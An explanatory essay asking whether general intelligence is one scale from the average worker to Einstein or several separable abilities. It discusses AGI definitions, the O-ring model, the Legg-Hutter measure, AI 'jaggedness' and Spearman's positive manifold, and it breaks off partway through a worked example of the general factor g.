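# Is General Intelligence One Scale from the Average Worker to Einstein, or Several Abilities?

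## The scale from the average worker to Einstein

General intelligence is the capacity, if there is a single one, that lets a mind do many different kinds of mental work. Scientific American noted in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others. In everyday talk, people go further and picture a line with an ordinary worker low down and Albert Einstein near the top. Researchers, executives and journalists now also ask where AI systems fall on this line. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI). The testing organisation METR explains in *AGI* that most people use the term to mean a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

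General intelligence may be a single scale on which minds can be ranked, at least roughly, or it may be several abilities, so that a mind can be very strong in one and very weak in another. The two views are hard to tell apart in people, because people who are better at one ability tend to be better at the others. The choice between them matters more for AI systems, some of which solve problems that most mathematicians can't but fail questions that a child could answer.

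### Yudkowsky's diagram and Hofstadter's objection

The version of this scale best known in debates about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes two diagrams he drew in his lectures. The first shows the scale as it appears in social life, a horizontal line from "village idiot" to Einstein. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, followed by the village idiot and Einstein close together. All four are near the left end, and the line continues to the right far beyond any human.

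He argued that Einstein and the village idiot share the same basic brain design, with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he called any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". The difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger. He thought people overrate the human range because humans are the only minds they deal with socially, and he added that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. He contrasted his diagram with one that Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had noticed some academics implicitly using, in which mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" and Einstein are evenly spaced.

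Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong because Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky says he was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction and pictured imaginary computers the size of planets at the right end of the scale. He conceded that this was reasoning from fiction. His explanation also does little to answer Hofstadter, who may have had no objection to putting such computers on the scale and simply thought that Einstein was a long way from the village idiot.

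The diagram has no units, so "close" and "far" mean little on it. Suppose, for illustration, that out of some large stock of problems a chimpanzee could solve 1, an ordinary person 10 and Einstein 100. By number of problems solved, the gap between Einstein and the ordinary person (90) is ten times the gap between the ordinary person and the chimpanzee (9). On a logarithmic scale, the two gaps are equal. Both scales rank the three in the same order, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either scale. Yudkowsky had the design of brains in mind, so if Hofstadter was thinking of what people achieve with their brains, they could both have been right.

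Yudkowsky's list of shared brain parts cannot explain why the village idiot should stand next to Einstein and far from the chimpanzee, because chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. His argument needs some measure of how much two brain designs differ, and the essay does not give one. Even if it did, a small difference in design might make a very large difference in what a brain can do.

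The picture remained in use despite these difficulties. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to argue that an AI system might seem to leap from village idiot to Einstein when it had moved only a short way along the scale.

### Two standards for human-level AI

People who ask whether AI has reached the human level do not all have the same human in mind.

An AI system meets the average-worker standard if it can do the work of an ordinary employee. The idea of judging machines by the work they could take over goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security described AI systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable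 work". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023).

The two definitions differ more than they seem to. A median employee does one job adequately, while a system that met the charter's definition would have to beat accountants at accounting, programmers at programming, and so on through most of the economy. Miessler, in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, interprets Altman in a way that narrows the gap. The co-worker is a solid performer, though no Mozart, whom an employer could hire to learn anything. For professional work, Miessler guesses that this person's IQ would be nearer 120 than the median of 100. On this reading, the worker is general because he or she can learn a new job, regardless of skill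 in the present one. Altman has since become vaguer. In a 2024 interview that Scientific American quoted, he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, prefers the Einstein standard, under which an AI system should be able to make the kind of discoveries that exceptional scientists make. At a summit in India in February 2026, he proposed an "Einstein test". An AI system would be trained only on knowledge available up to 1911, to see whether it could arrive on its own at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI", in the wording of Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He did not think that current systems would pass. He said they solve what already exists and do not generate new scientific hypotheses of that calibre, according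 to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

He had already explained his reasoning a month earlier at Davos. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Hassabis said AI had begun to prove conjectures that people had put forward, but that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture was "much harder".

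A variant of the test gives an AI system only what was known by 1901 and asks it to come up with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an opinion essay on a Chinese business site, explains why this would be hard. The ideas and results needed were already in print. Newton's mechanics required speeds to add up, Maxwell's equations gave light one fixed speed, and Michelson and Morley had looked for the "ether wind" that might have reconciled the two and had not found it. Most physicists looked for an explanation that kept the old framework, but Einstein gave up the assumption that time is the same for everyone. The essayist predicts that an AI system would find the contradiction and propose many repairs, but would judge them by the standards of the old texts it had learned from, and so would never drop the assumption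 that caused the contradiction.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argues that Einstein needed abduction to arrive at general relativity. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain what one sees. Induction draws a rule from many cases, and Einstein had few relevant observations. Deduction applies a rule to a case, so it could not supply the theory's axioms, which are where deduction begins. In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew the step from experience to axioms as a "jump". Zahavy grants that a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained system behind ChatGPT, could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but he holds that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump. His argument that Einstein needed abduction is persuasive, but one episode in the history of physics cannot establish that a language model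 is incapable of it. Researchers have begun to test such claims with models trained only on historical texts, as Spektrum reports in *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*.

Whether AI has reached human-level general intelligence depends partly on the standard used. In Kahn's article from Davos, Hassabis says today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while Altman thinks AI is already beginning to slip past that level. They disagree about the machines, and perhaps commercial interest plays a part, but they also use different standards. Nearly everyone who has ever lived, including most physicists of 1911, would fail the Einstein test, so a system that fails it may still have all the general intelligence of an ordinary worker. Hassabis would probably accept that, since he compares AI with what humans have achieved as a species, and no single person has to meet his definition.

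### What the standards test

Einstein is on the scale because of his novelty, the ability to produce correct and valuable ideas that were not already known. These ideas need not be grand. A nurse shows novelty when she works out that the infections on her ward come from a sink, when nobody had suspected the plumbing.

Employers mostly pay for other things. One is reliability, the ability to succeed every time on tasks one can do, and to fail predictably. A reliable pharmacist fills hundreds of prescriptions without a mix-up, and phones the doctor when she cannot read the handwriting. Hassabis finds current AI least like a human expert in how it fails. As *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East summarizes his point, experts do not fail at easier versions of problems they have mastered, and AI systems still do. Another is adaptability, the ability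 to learn quickly what an unfamiliar situation requires. A temp who starts on Monday at an office whose software and unwritten rules are new to her, and is doing useful work by Wednesday, is very adaptable. Miessler thinks this ability matters most in Altman's co-worker.

Jaggedness is a profile of strengths and weaknesses far more uneven than a person's. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, popularized the word in this sense. In 2024, as The Indian Express recounts, he wrote that with AI some things "work extremely well (by human standards)" while others "fail catastrophically", and that it is not always obvious which is which. In people, he added, knowledge and problem-solving are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The same article gives an example. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International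 Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. This is one trick question, and later models may well get it right, but few adults would have made that mistake. Karpathy's qualification "by human standards" also matters, because jaggedness is judged against the human profile, and a creature with different talents might find people jagged.

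A dissociation is a case in which a system is strong in one ability and weak in another that usually accompanies it in people. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly but cannot recognise that a restaurant bill of £4,000 for two must be a mistake, which a person who could multiply that well would almost certainly notice.

Most evidence on this question comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark scores can mislead because skills that go together in people may not go together in machines. For example, a person who passes a driving test can usually also drive in an unfamiliar town. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Scientific American that a machine's score on a human exam does not mean it can do what a person with a similar score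 could do.

### Three claims in one picture

Anyone who places an average worker, Einstein and an AI system on one scale makes at least three claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

The weakest claim is that all minds can be put in order. This is trivially possible, since one can average each mind's scores over many tasks and sort the averages. The claim has content only if a mind's place in the order roughly predicts how it does on the separate tasks. Evidence against it would be strengths that persistently cross across many systems, with one system far ahead on a broad family of tasks, another far ahead on a different family, and only taste to decide which family should weigh more. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who denies in Scientific American that general intelligence exists at all, thinks such crossings occur among humans. In her view, young children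 learn fast and flexibly, but the same flux in their minds makes them poor long-term planners. A defender of the single scale could reply that a rough order survives some crossings, but would then have to say how many.

Claiming that the distance from the average worker to Einstein is small requires a unit of measurement as well as an order. For AI, a convenient unit is time or effort. One can compare how long developers took to bring machines up to an ordinary person's level at some activity with how long they then took to match the best people. If the distance is small, AI systems should pass through the human range quickly. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated this distance. It might also be short in one game and long in scientific research, in which case there would be no single distance.

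Putting the average worker and Einstein on one scale also suggests that a system at Einstein's level must already have the worker's abilities, though people seldom say so. This is roughly true of people. Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that what is easy for humans is hard for machines and vice versa, is an old reason to doubt that it is true of machines. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of adaptability, goes further in The Indian Express, saying that AI "does not have general intelligence" but "a lot of different skills". If he is right, there is no reason to expect machines to gain these skills in the same order as humans.

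Hassabis's view of AGI depends on this claim more than he seems to notice. He wants AGI to have every human capability, and at the same summit he complained that systems which win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad still make mistakes in elementary maths. "A true general intelligence system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness", he said (Mathrubhumi, 2026). Yet he also holds that finding general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 would be enough to show AGI. These views are consistent only if any system able to make that discovery would also get elementary maths right, since otherwise it could pass the Einstein test without meeting his definition.

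A system that made discoveries at the level of exceptional scientists but could not do ordinary work would refute the claim. Great scientists also make isolated blunders, so the system would have to fail frequently at tasks that nearly all workers manage, even with the same tools, time and instructions as the workers.

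## Whether minds can be ranked on one line: the arguments from definition

If novelty, reliability and adaptability are separate abilities, ranking minds on one line requires combining several scores into one number. There are many ways to do this, and different ways can put the same two minds in opposite orders.

### From several scores to one ranking

Two imaginary AI systems are each scored out of ten. System A scores 9 on novelty, 3 on reliability and 4 on adaptability. System B scores 4, 8 and 7 on the same measures. A resembles an erratic genius, and B resembles a good employee.

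A third system, C, scores 3, 2 and 4. A does at least as well as C on every ability and better on two, so A dominates C, meaning that it ranks higher however much weight we give each ability. B also dominates C. But neither A nor B dominates the other, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which is more intelligent. An order that ranks some pairs but not others is a partial order.

Ranking A against B requires deciding how much each ability counts. With equal weights, B leads by 6.33 to 5.33. If novelty gets a weight of 0.7 and the other two get 0.15 each, A leads by 7.35 to 5.05. If reliability and adaptability always share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when novelty's weight exceeds four-ninths. Someone who holds the Einstein standard would probably give novelty more than that, and a pharmacy that needs prescriptions filled would give it much less. The scores don't show that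 either weighting is wrong.

### Sums, products and weakest links

In a weighted average, strengths offset weaknesses, so A's 9 for novelty partly makes up for its 3 for reliability. Some work follows this rule. The economist Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, describes "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers supply as much effective labour as one excellent worker.

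In other work, a single weakness spoils everything. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production of this kind. He took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In his model a product needs n tasks, and each worker has a skill q, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95 times out of 100 and ruin the product the other five times. Expected output is

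k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made a mistake. The important part is the product in brackets. If one q is zero, output is zero, however good the other workers are. Nor can a firm use quantity to replace quality. Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for one good one.

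Multiplying also turns small differences in skill into large differences in output. Over ten tasks, workers with a q of 0.99 keep about 90% of the product's value, and workers with a q of 0.90 keep about 35%. A 10% advantage on each task becomes a 160% advantage on the whole job.

B comes out ahead if we multiply each one's scores together or compare only their weakest abilities. In some work, only the strongest ability counts, because one success makes up for any number of failures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost never wrong, with scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate would transform the world.

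| Rule | A (9, 3, 4) | B (4, 8, 7) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.33 | 6.33 | B |
| Weights of 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 7.35 | 5.05 | A |
| Product | 108 | 224 | B |
| Weakest ability | 3 | 4 | B |
| Strongest ability | 9 | 8 | A |

Kremer was writing about different workers who each do one task, so applying his argument to a single mind assumes that its abilities combine in the same way. That assumption is plausible when a job needs all of those abilities. For example, someone who runs a drug trial alone needs to have an idea worth testing, give hundreds of correct doses and respond sensibly when a patient reacts unexpectedly.

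The assumption is less plausible when someone else can catch the mistakes. In a variant of Kremer's model, work passes through stages, and workers throw out defective items before anyone puts more effort into them. His example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. System A might be very valuable in such a studio, provided that its ideas are easy to check. So the choice between sums and products depends on whether others can catch the mistakes.

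### A formula for universal intelligence

Perhaps the weights could come from mathematics, and nobody's taste would matter. The best-known attempt is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

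Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence. The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far, so it could be a chess program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment, and guessing how many of two coins will land heads is another. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in a given environment, so it measures success there on a scale from 0 to 1.

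The remaining term is the weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, since an agent that follows it will tend to do well where simple environments count most.

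Breadth raises an agent's score more than excellence in one field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would score near the maximum in chess. But chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight in the formula is tiny, and Deep Blue would fail at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have brought rewards. They also note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

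Legg and Hutter's definition puts all agents on what they call "a single scale". Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward". But a quantity can be real even if we can only estimate it.

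The choice of computer is a worse problem, because it can reverse the ranking of two agents. The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose there were only two environments, a card game that takes 3 bits to describe and a maze that takes 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.5 in the card game and 0.1 in the maze has a weighted total of about 0.066, while an agent that earns 0.2 and 1.0 has about 0.056. Now switch to a machine with a built-in command for mazes, on which the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 5. The first agent drops to about 0.028 and the second rises to about 0.131.

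Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Without that restriction, the effect can be large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They proved that there is always another machine on which the same AIXI scores as close to zero as one likes, while the best possible score on that machine is close to 1.

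The proof needs only one environment. If the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, it gets no reward from then on, and if it takes any other first action, it gets the maximum reward forever. The proof then uses a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. A related argument shows that any agent a computer could run, including one that always does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

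Dominance compares agents without using weights. One agent dominates another, and so counts as more intelligent, if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, as A and B did compared with C. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, one can build an environment that leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards the first agent forever and punishes the second.

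These results are about worst cases, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. But they also report that nobody had found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine be translatable into some standard machine by a short program raises the same question about the choice of standard machine. A defender of the formula might reply that the real world contains few environments designed to punish cleverness, and that we should weight environments by how often minds actually meet them. This seems reasonable, but the weights would then depend on whose experience we use, and an employer and a physicist, who meet different environments, would still choose different weights.

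Other critics object to the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. If that is right, the formula is a poor guide to the distance between an average worker and Einstein. A physics department or a hospital ward surely takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so outperforming others there would hardly raise Einstein's score. Legg and Hutter did not claim to know where people belong on their scale. They wondered whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might score no better than some learning algorithms.

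### Skill and the ability to acquire it

There is also disagreement about what the score should measure. François Chollet says that AI has many skills and no general intelligence. This remark draws on a distinction he made years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), between skill at particular tasks and the ability to acquire new skills. He argues that AI researchers have relied on both ideas without always noticing the difference. He connects them with the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

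Two people may play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand. They have the same skill, but the first acquired it far more efficiently. On the second conception of intelligence, a high benchmark score may show only that a system's developers gave it a lot of practice. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test the ability to learn.

Legg and Hutter asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. They thought the answer depended on the time allowed. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may just have experience, and someone who solves it after trying a vast number of answers may not be very intelligent either. Their formula for intelligence partly accounts for this, because an agent that learns sooner usually collects more reward.

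Measuring how efficiently minds learn, rather than how skilled they are, doesn't by itself produce a single scale. Some people pick up languages quickly but dance steps slowly. A measure of general learning efficiency has to combine efficiency at different kinds of learning, so someone again has to choose the weights. There would be one scale only if minds that learn one kind of thing quickly also learn the others quickly.

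### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the fullest recent case against ranking minds on a single scale. They call the view that minds can be ranked this way the linear model. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. People who predict an exponential explosion of intelligence need the linear model, since otherwise there is no single quantity to grow exponentially.

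Critics make three objections to treating "human level" as a point on this line. First, people keep moving it, as they did when they stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once computers had mastered it. Second, it is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. One could list types of task, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X, but some Model Y, about as plausible, would always give a very different result. Third, it is hard to see why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and humans are bad at many things, such as holding many items in working memory.

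Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that general intelligence may not be one thing. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude much of what people and AI systems do, and including it requires deciding how much weight to give it. They therefore define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments, and they see no way to reduce this to one number without making arbitrary choices.

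Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant" systems for AI systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider thinks today's chatbots are general in the sense that they can handle many kinds of topic and respond flexibly to new situations. But to make a chatbot indistinguishable from a normal adult, its developers would have to make it worse at what it does best as well as better at what it does badly. She warns that people who expect AI to pass through a human-like stage on its way to superintelligence could be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but they prefer to call such intelligence "strange", as opposed to "familiar", and they discuss why many autistic people dislike the word "savant".

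Schneider's warning is compatible with a single scale. Climbers must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit, but they can take different paths. Likewise, a system could reach an overall human level with a very inhuman profile of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who make this comparison, add that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

On their view, enthusiasts cannot infer much from a high score on an IQ test, for the reason Mitchell gave about human exams. Sceptics also cannot infer from a ridiculous mistake that a system lacks general intelligence. Engineers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice, but humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans are unintelligent. The same would apply to the chatbots that recommended walking to the repair shop. One such answer is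 weak evidence of what else a system can do, though many such answers would be evidence that it could not replace an employee.

Model X and Model Y are the weakest part of the case. Someone can always choose other weights, but other plausible weights need not give a very different ranking. For example, no set of positive weights puts system C above system B. How often the plausible models disagree depends on how the abilities correlate in the minds being ranked, and no definition can settle that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to granting this when they write that a single scale would lose a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak".

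### The comparison with size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, argues that machines can never be larger than people. It questions what "human-level largeness" could mean, since a machine might match a person in height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. A footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". Because there are infinitely many measures and no agreement on which to use, the paper concludes that any future machine would be larger than humans on some and smaller on others.

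The satire's argument has the same form as the argument against ranking minds, but its conclusion is absurd, since a cargo ship is larger than a person whatever formula for size one uses. A quantity can therefore be vague and have many dimensions and still allow confident comparisons.

The analogy with physical size best supports ranking minds on one line when the difference is huge, because a ship exceeds a person in height, volume and weight alike. For objects of similar size, the ranking depends on the measure. A stepladder is taller than a washing machine but much lighter, so neither has to be called the larger one. The comparison that interests people most may be more like this one, because the average worker and Einstein are both human, and present AI systems beat both of them at some tasks and lose to both at others.

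*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post on a newsletter about AGI, uses the satire to defend the line from village idiot to Einstein. It treats the single line as a simplification and proposes to define AGI as the point at which nobody can find a way in which AI is less capable than humans. This definition doesn't need to weight different abilities, because AI must at least match humans in all of them. But it is extremely demanding, and the post acknowledges that humans may not meet the same standard relative to chimpanzees, which may be smarter than people in very specific ways.

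The post then argues from power. Humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them, even if chimpanzees do some things better. This is a good reason to think that the lack of a single scale should not reassure anyone worried about very capable AI. But it is an argument about power rather than intelligence, and power also depends on numbers, tools and cooperation. A reader commented that AI systems will probably always do some things that look incredibly dumb, however skilled they become, so any danger from them would look weirder than people usually imagine.

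### Whether Einstein is near or far

Even people who accept a single order can disagree about distances on it, as Yudkowsky and Hofstadter did. But two theories that give different distances can be the same theory in different units. Suppose that in one theory, Einstein was only slightly more intelligent than a typical physicist, but scientific output rises very steeply with intelligence. The physicist scores 1, Einstein scores 2, and output is 100 raised to the power of the score. In the other theory, Einstein was vastly more intelligent, and output is proportional to intelligence. The physicist scores 100, Einstein scores 10,000, and output equals the score. Both theories predict outputs of 100 and 10,000, so no observation could tell them apart.

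Kremer's model shows how a gap can be small in one unit and large in another. In a project of fifty steps, each of which must succeed, someone who keeps 99% of the value at each step finishes with about 60% of it, while someone who keeps 90% finishes with about half of one percent. The first person is 10% better per step and more than a hundred times better over the project. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about football. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder, but the best players can be ahead by orders of magnitude in earnings and championships.

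The same essay argues that nearly all measures of intelligence have this problem. IQ testers rank people by their scores and then assign numbers so that the ranks fit a bell curve. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are therefore equal by convention, and may not be equal differences in intelligence. METR's time horizon for AI has the same problem, even though it is measured in minutes. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The essay gives 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one upgrade would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the upgrade is about 1.3, while getting from one minute to 293 took more than eight.

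Games are a partial exception. Chess ratings can be converted into odds of winning, and odds have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one player has twice another's odds against the same opponent. This works because being good at a game is almost the same thing as winning it, whereas few people would define a good physicist as one who beats other physicists.

Units can even affect the order when several abilities are averaged. Suppose a tester stretches the top of the novelty scale, so that A's 9 becomes a 20 and B's 4 stays the same. A and B keep their order on novelty, but with equal weights A's average rises to 9 and overtakes B's 6.33, although neither system has changed.

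People can still meaningfully rank minds on each ability and measure the consequences in their own units, such as discoveries, wages or years.

### Correlated abilities and physical fitness

The best defence of the single scale is that people already use such scales successfully. Sprinting and high jumping are different abilities, and one athlete may be better at sprinting while another is better at jumping. But people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so it is useful to call someone very fit, even without first agreeing on a uniquely correct formula for fitness.

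The more strongly the abilities are correlated, the less the weights matter. Suppose two judges rank the same large group on novelty, reliability and adaptability, and the scores on each ability are equally spread out. The first judge gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.15 each, while the second gives reliability 0.7 and the others 0.15 each. If the three abilities are unrelated, the judges' overall scores have a correlation of 0.43. If each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.6, the judges' scores correlate at 0.85. At 0.9 the figure rises to 0.97, so the judges produce almost the same ranking even though they disagree about which ability matters most. If each pair of abilities has a correlation of −0.3, so that people who are better at one tend to be worse at the others, the judges' scores are almost uncorrelated.

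The two views differ mainly on whether abilities rise and fall together, which makes the single-scale view a claim about the world. A defender can grant Chilson and Schwitzgebel that there are countless goals and environments and no correct way of weighting them, and still say that one number is a good summary if the abilities rise and fall together. There are some reasons to expect that they do in AI systems. Developers now use the same general learning methods for many kinds of task, so improving a method may improve performance on all of them. Developers also have an incentive to fix whatever is weakest. But they can train a system intensively for one kind of task and leave its other abilities roughly as they were, which is harder to do with a person.

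People's scores on different tests correlate, but a correlation describes only the population in which it was measured. Fast human runners are often good at other sports because they have the same kind of body as other people, in better condition. A cheetah can outrun all of them but can't throw a javelin, so the correlation among humans doesn't extend to cheetahs.

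## Test scores, achievement and job performance in people

For more than a century, psychologists have measured how strongly human abilities correlate. Most of their evidence comes from short tests with known answers, such as vocabulary questions, arithmetic and shape puzzles. These tests cannot directly show whether someone will have an original idea, avoid mistakes at work or cope with a new job. Researchers have therefore also followed high scorers into their careers and compared employees' scores with supervisors' ratings of their work.

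### The positive manifold

The British psychologist Charles Spearman published the founding study, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, in 1904. He studied 33 boys at a preparatory school, 22 of whom took music lessons. He collected their exam results in classics, French, English and mathematics, obtained a ranking of their musical talent, and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures line up perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between pitch and music. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between different mental tests the positive manifold.

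Spearman also noticed that classics had the highest correlations with the other measures, followed by French, English and mathematics, and that this order hardly changed from column to column. A single common ability would produce such a pattern. If classics correlates at 0.9 with this ability, mathematics at 0.8 and music at 0.6, and the three have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with the ability. Classics and mathematics then correlate at 0.72, classics and music at 0.54, and mathematics and music at 0.48. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity were "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets left open whether the common source was one thing.

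Spearman's samples were tiny, and he adjusted his correlations upwards to allow for errors of measurement. At a village school where he tested 24 children, the adjusted correlation between general intelligence and general sharpness of the senses was 1.01, above the maximum possible value of 1. He averaged this with lower figures from another method and concluded that general intelligence and general sharpness of the senses were the same thing. Later researchers found a much weaker link. Spearman was more careful about individuals. He pointed out that a correlation describes a tendency and allows for exceptions, such as the best musician in the preparatory school, who was far from the top intellectually.

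The positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, has held up very well. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post by a defender of general intelligence, describes a study in which twins and their relatives took 42 tests from three separately designed sets. All 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. The post replies to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argued that the correlations are positive because test makers choose tests that correlate. But some test makers who rejected general intelligence still found only positive correlations. The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson test was meant to measure nine broad abilities, and the correlations among its 29 parts ranged from 0.05 to 0.73.

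The psychologist J. P. Guilford, who thought there might be as many as 160 separate abilities, reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were close to zero. But most of the people he tested were university students, and correlations are weaker in a sample with a narrow range of ability. Similarly, height predicts basketball performance much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall, than it would in the whole population. When another researcher corrected Guilford's figures for this and similar distortions, all the correlations were positive.

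### How a general factor comes out of the scores

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises a set of positively correlated scores. To see how to calculate it, suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
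| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

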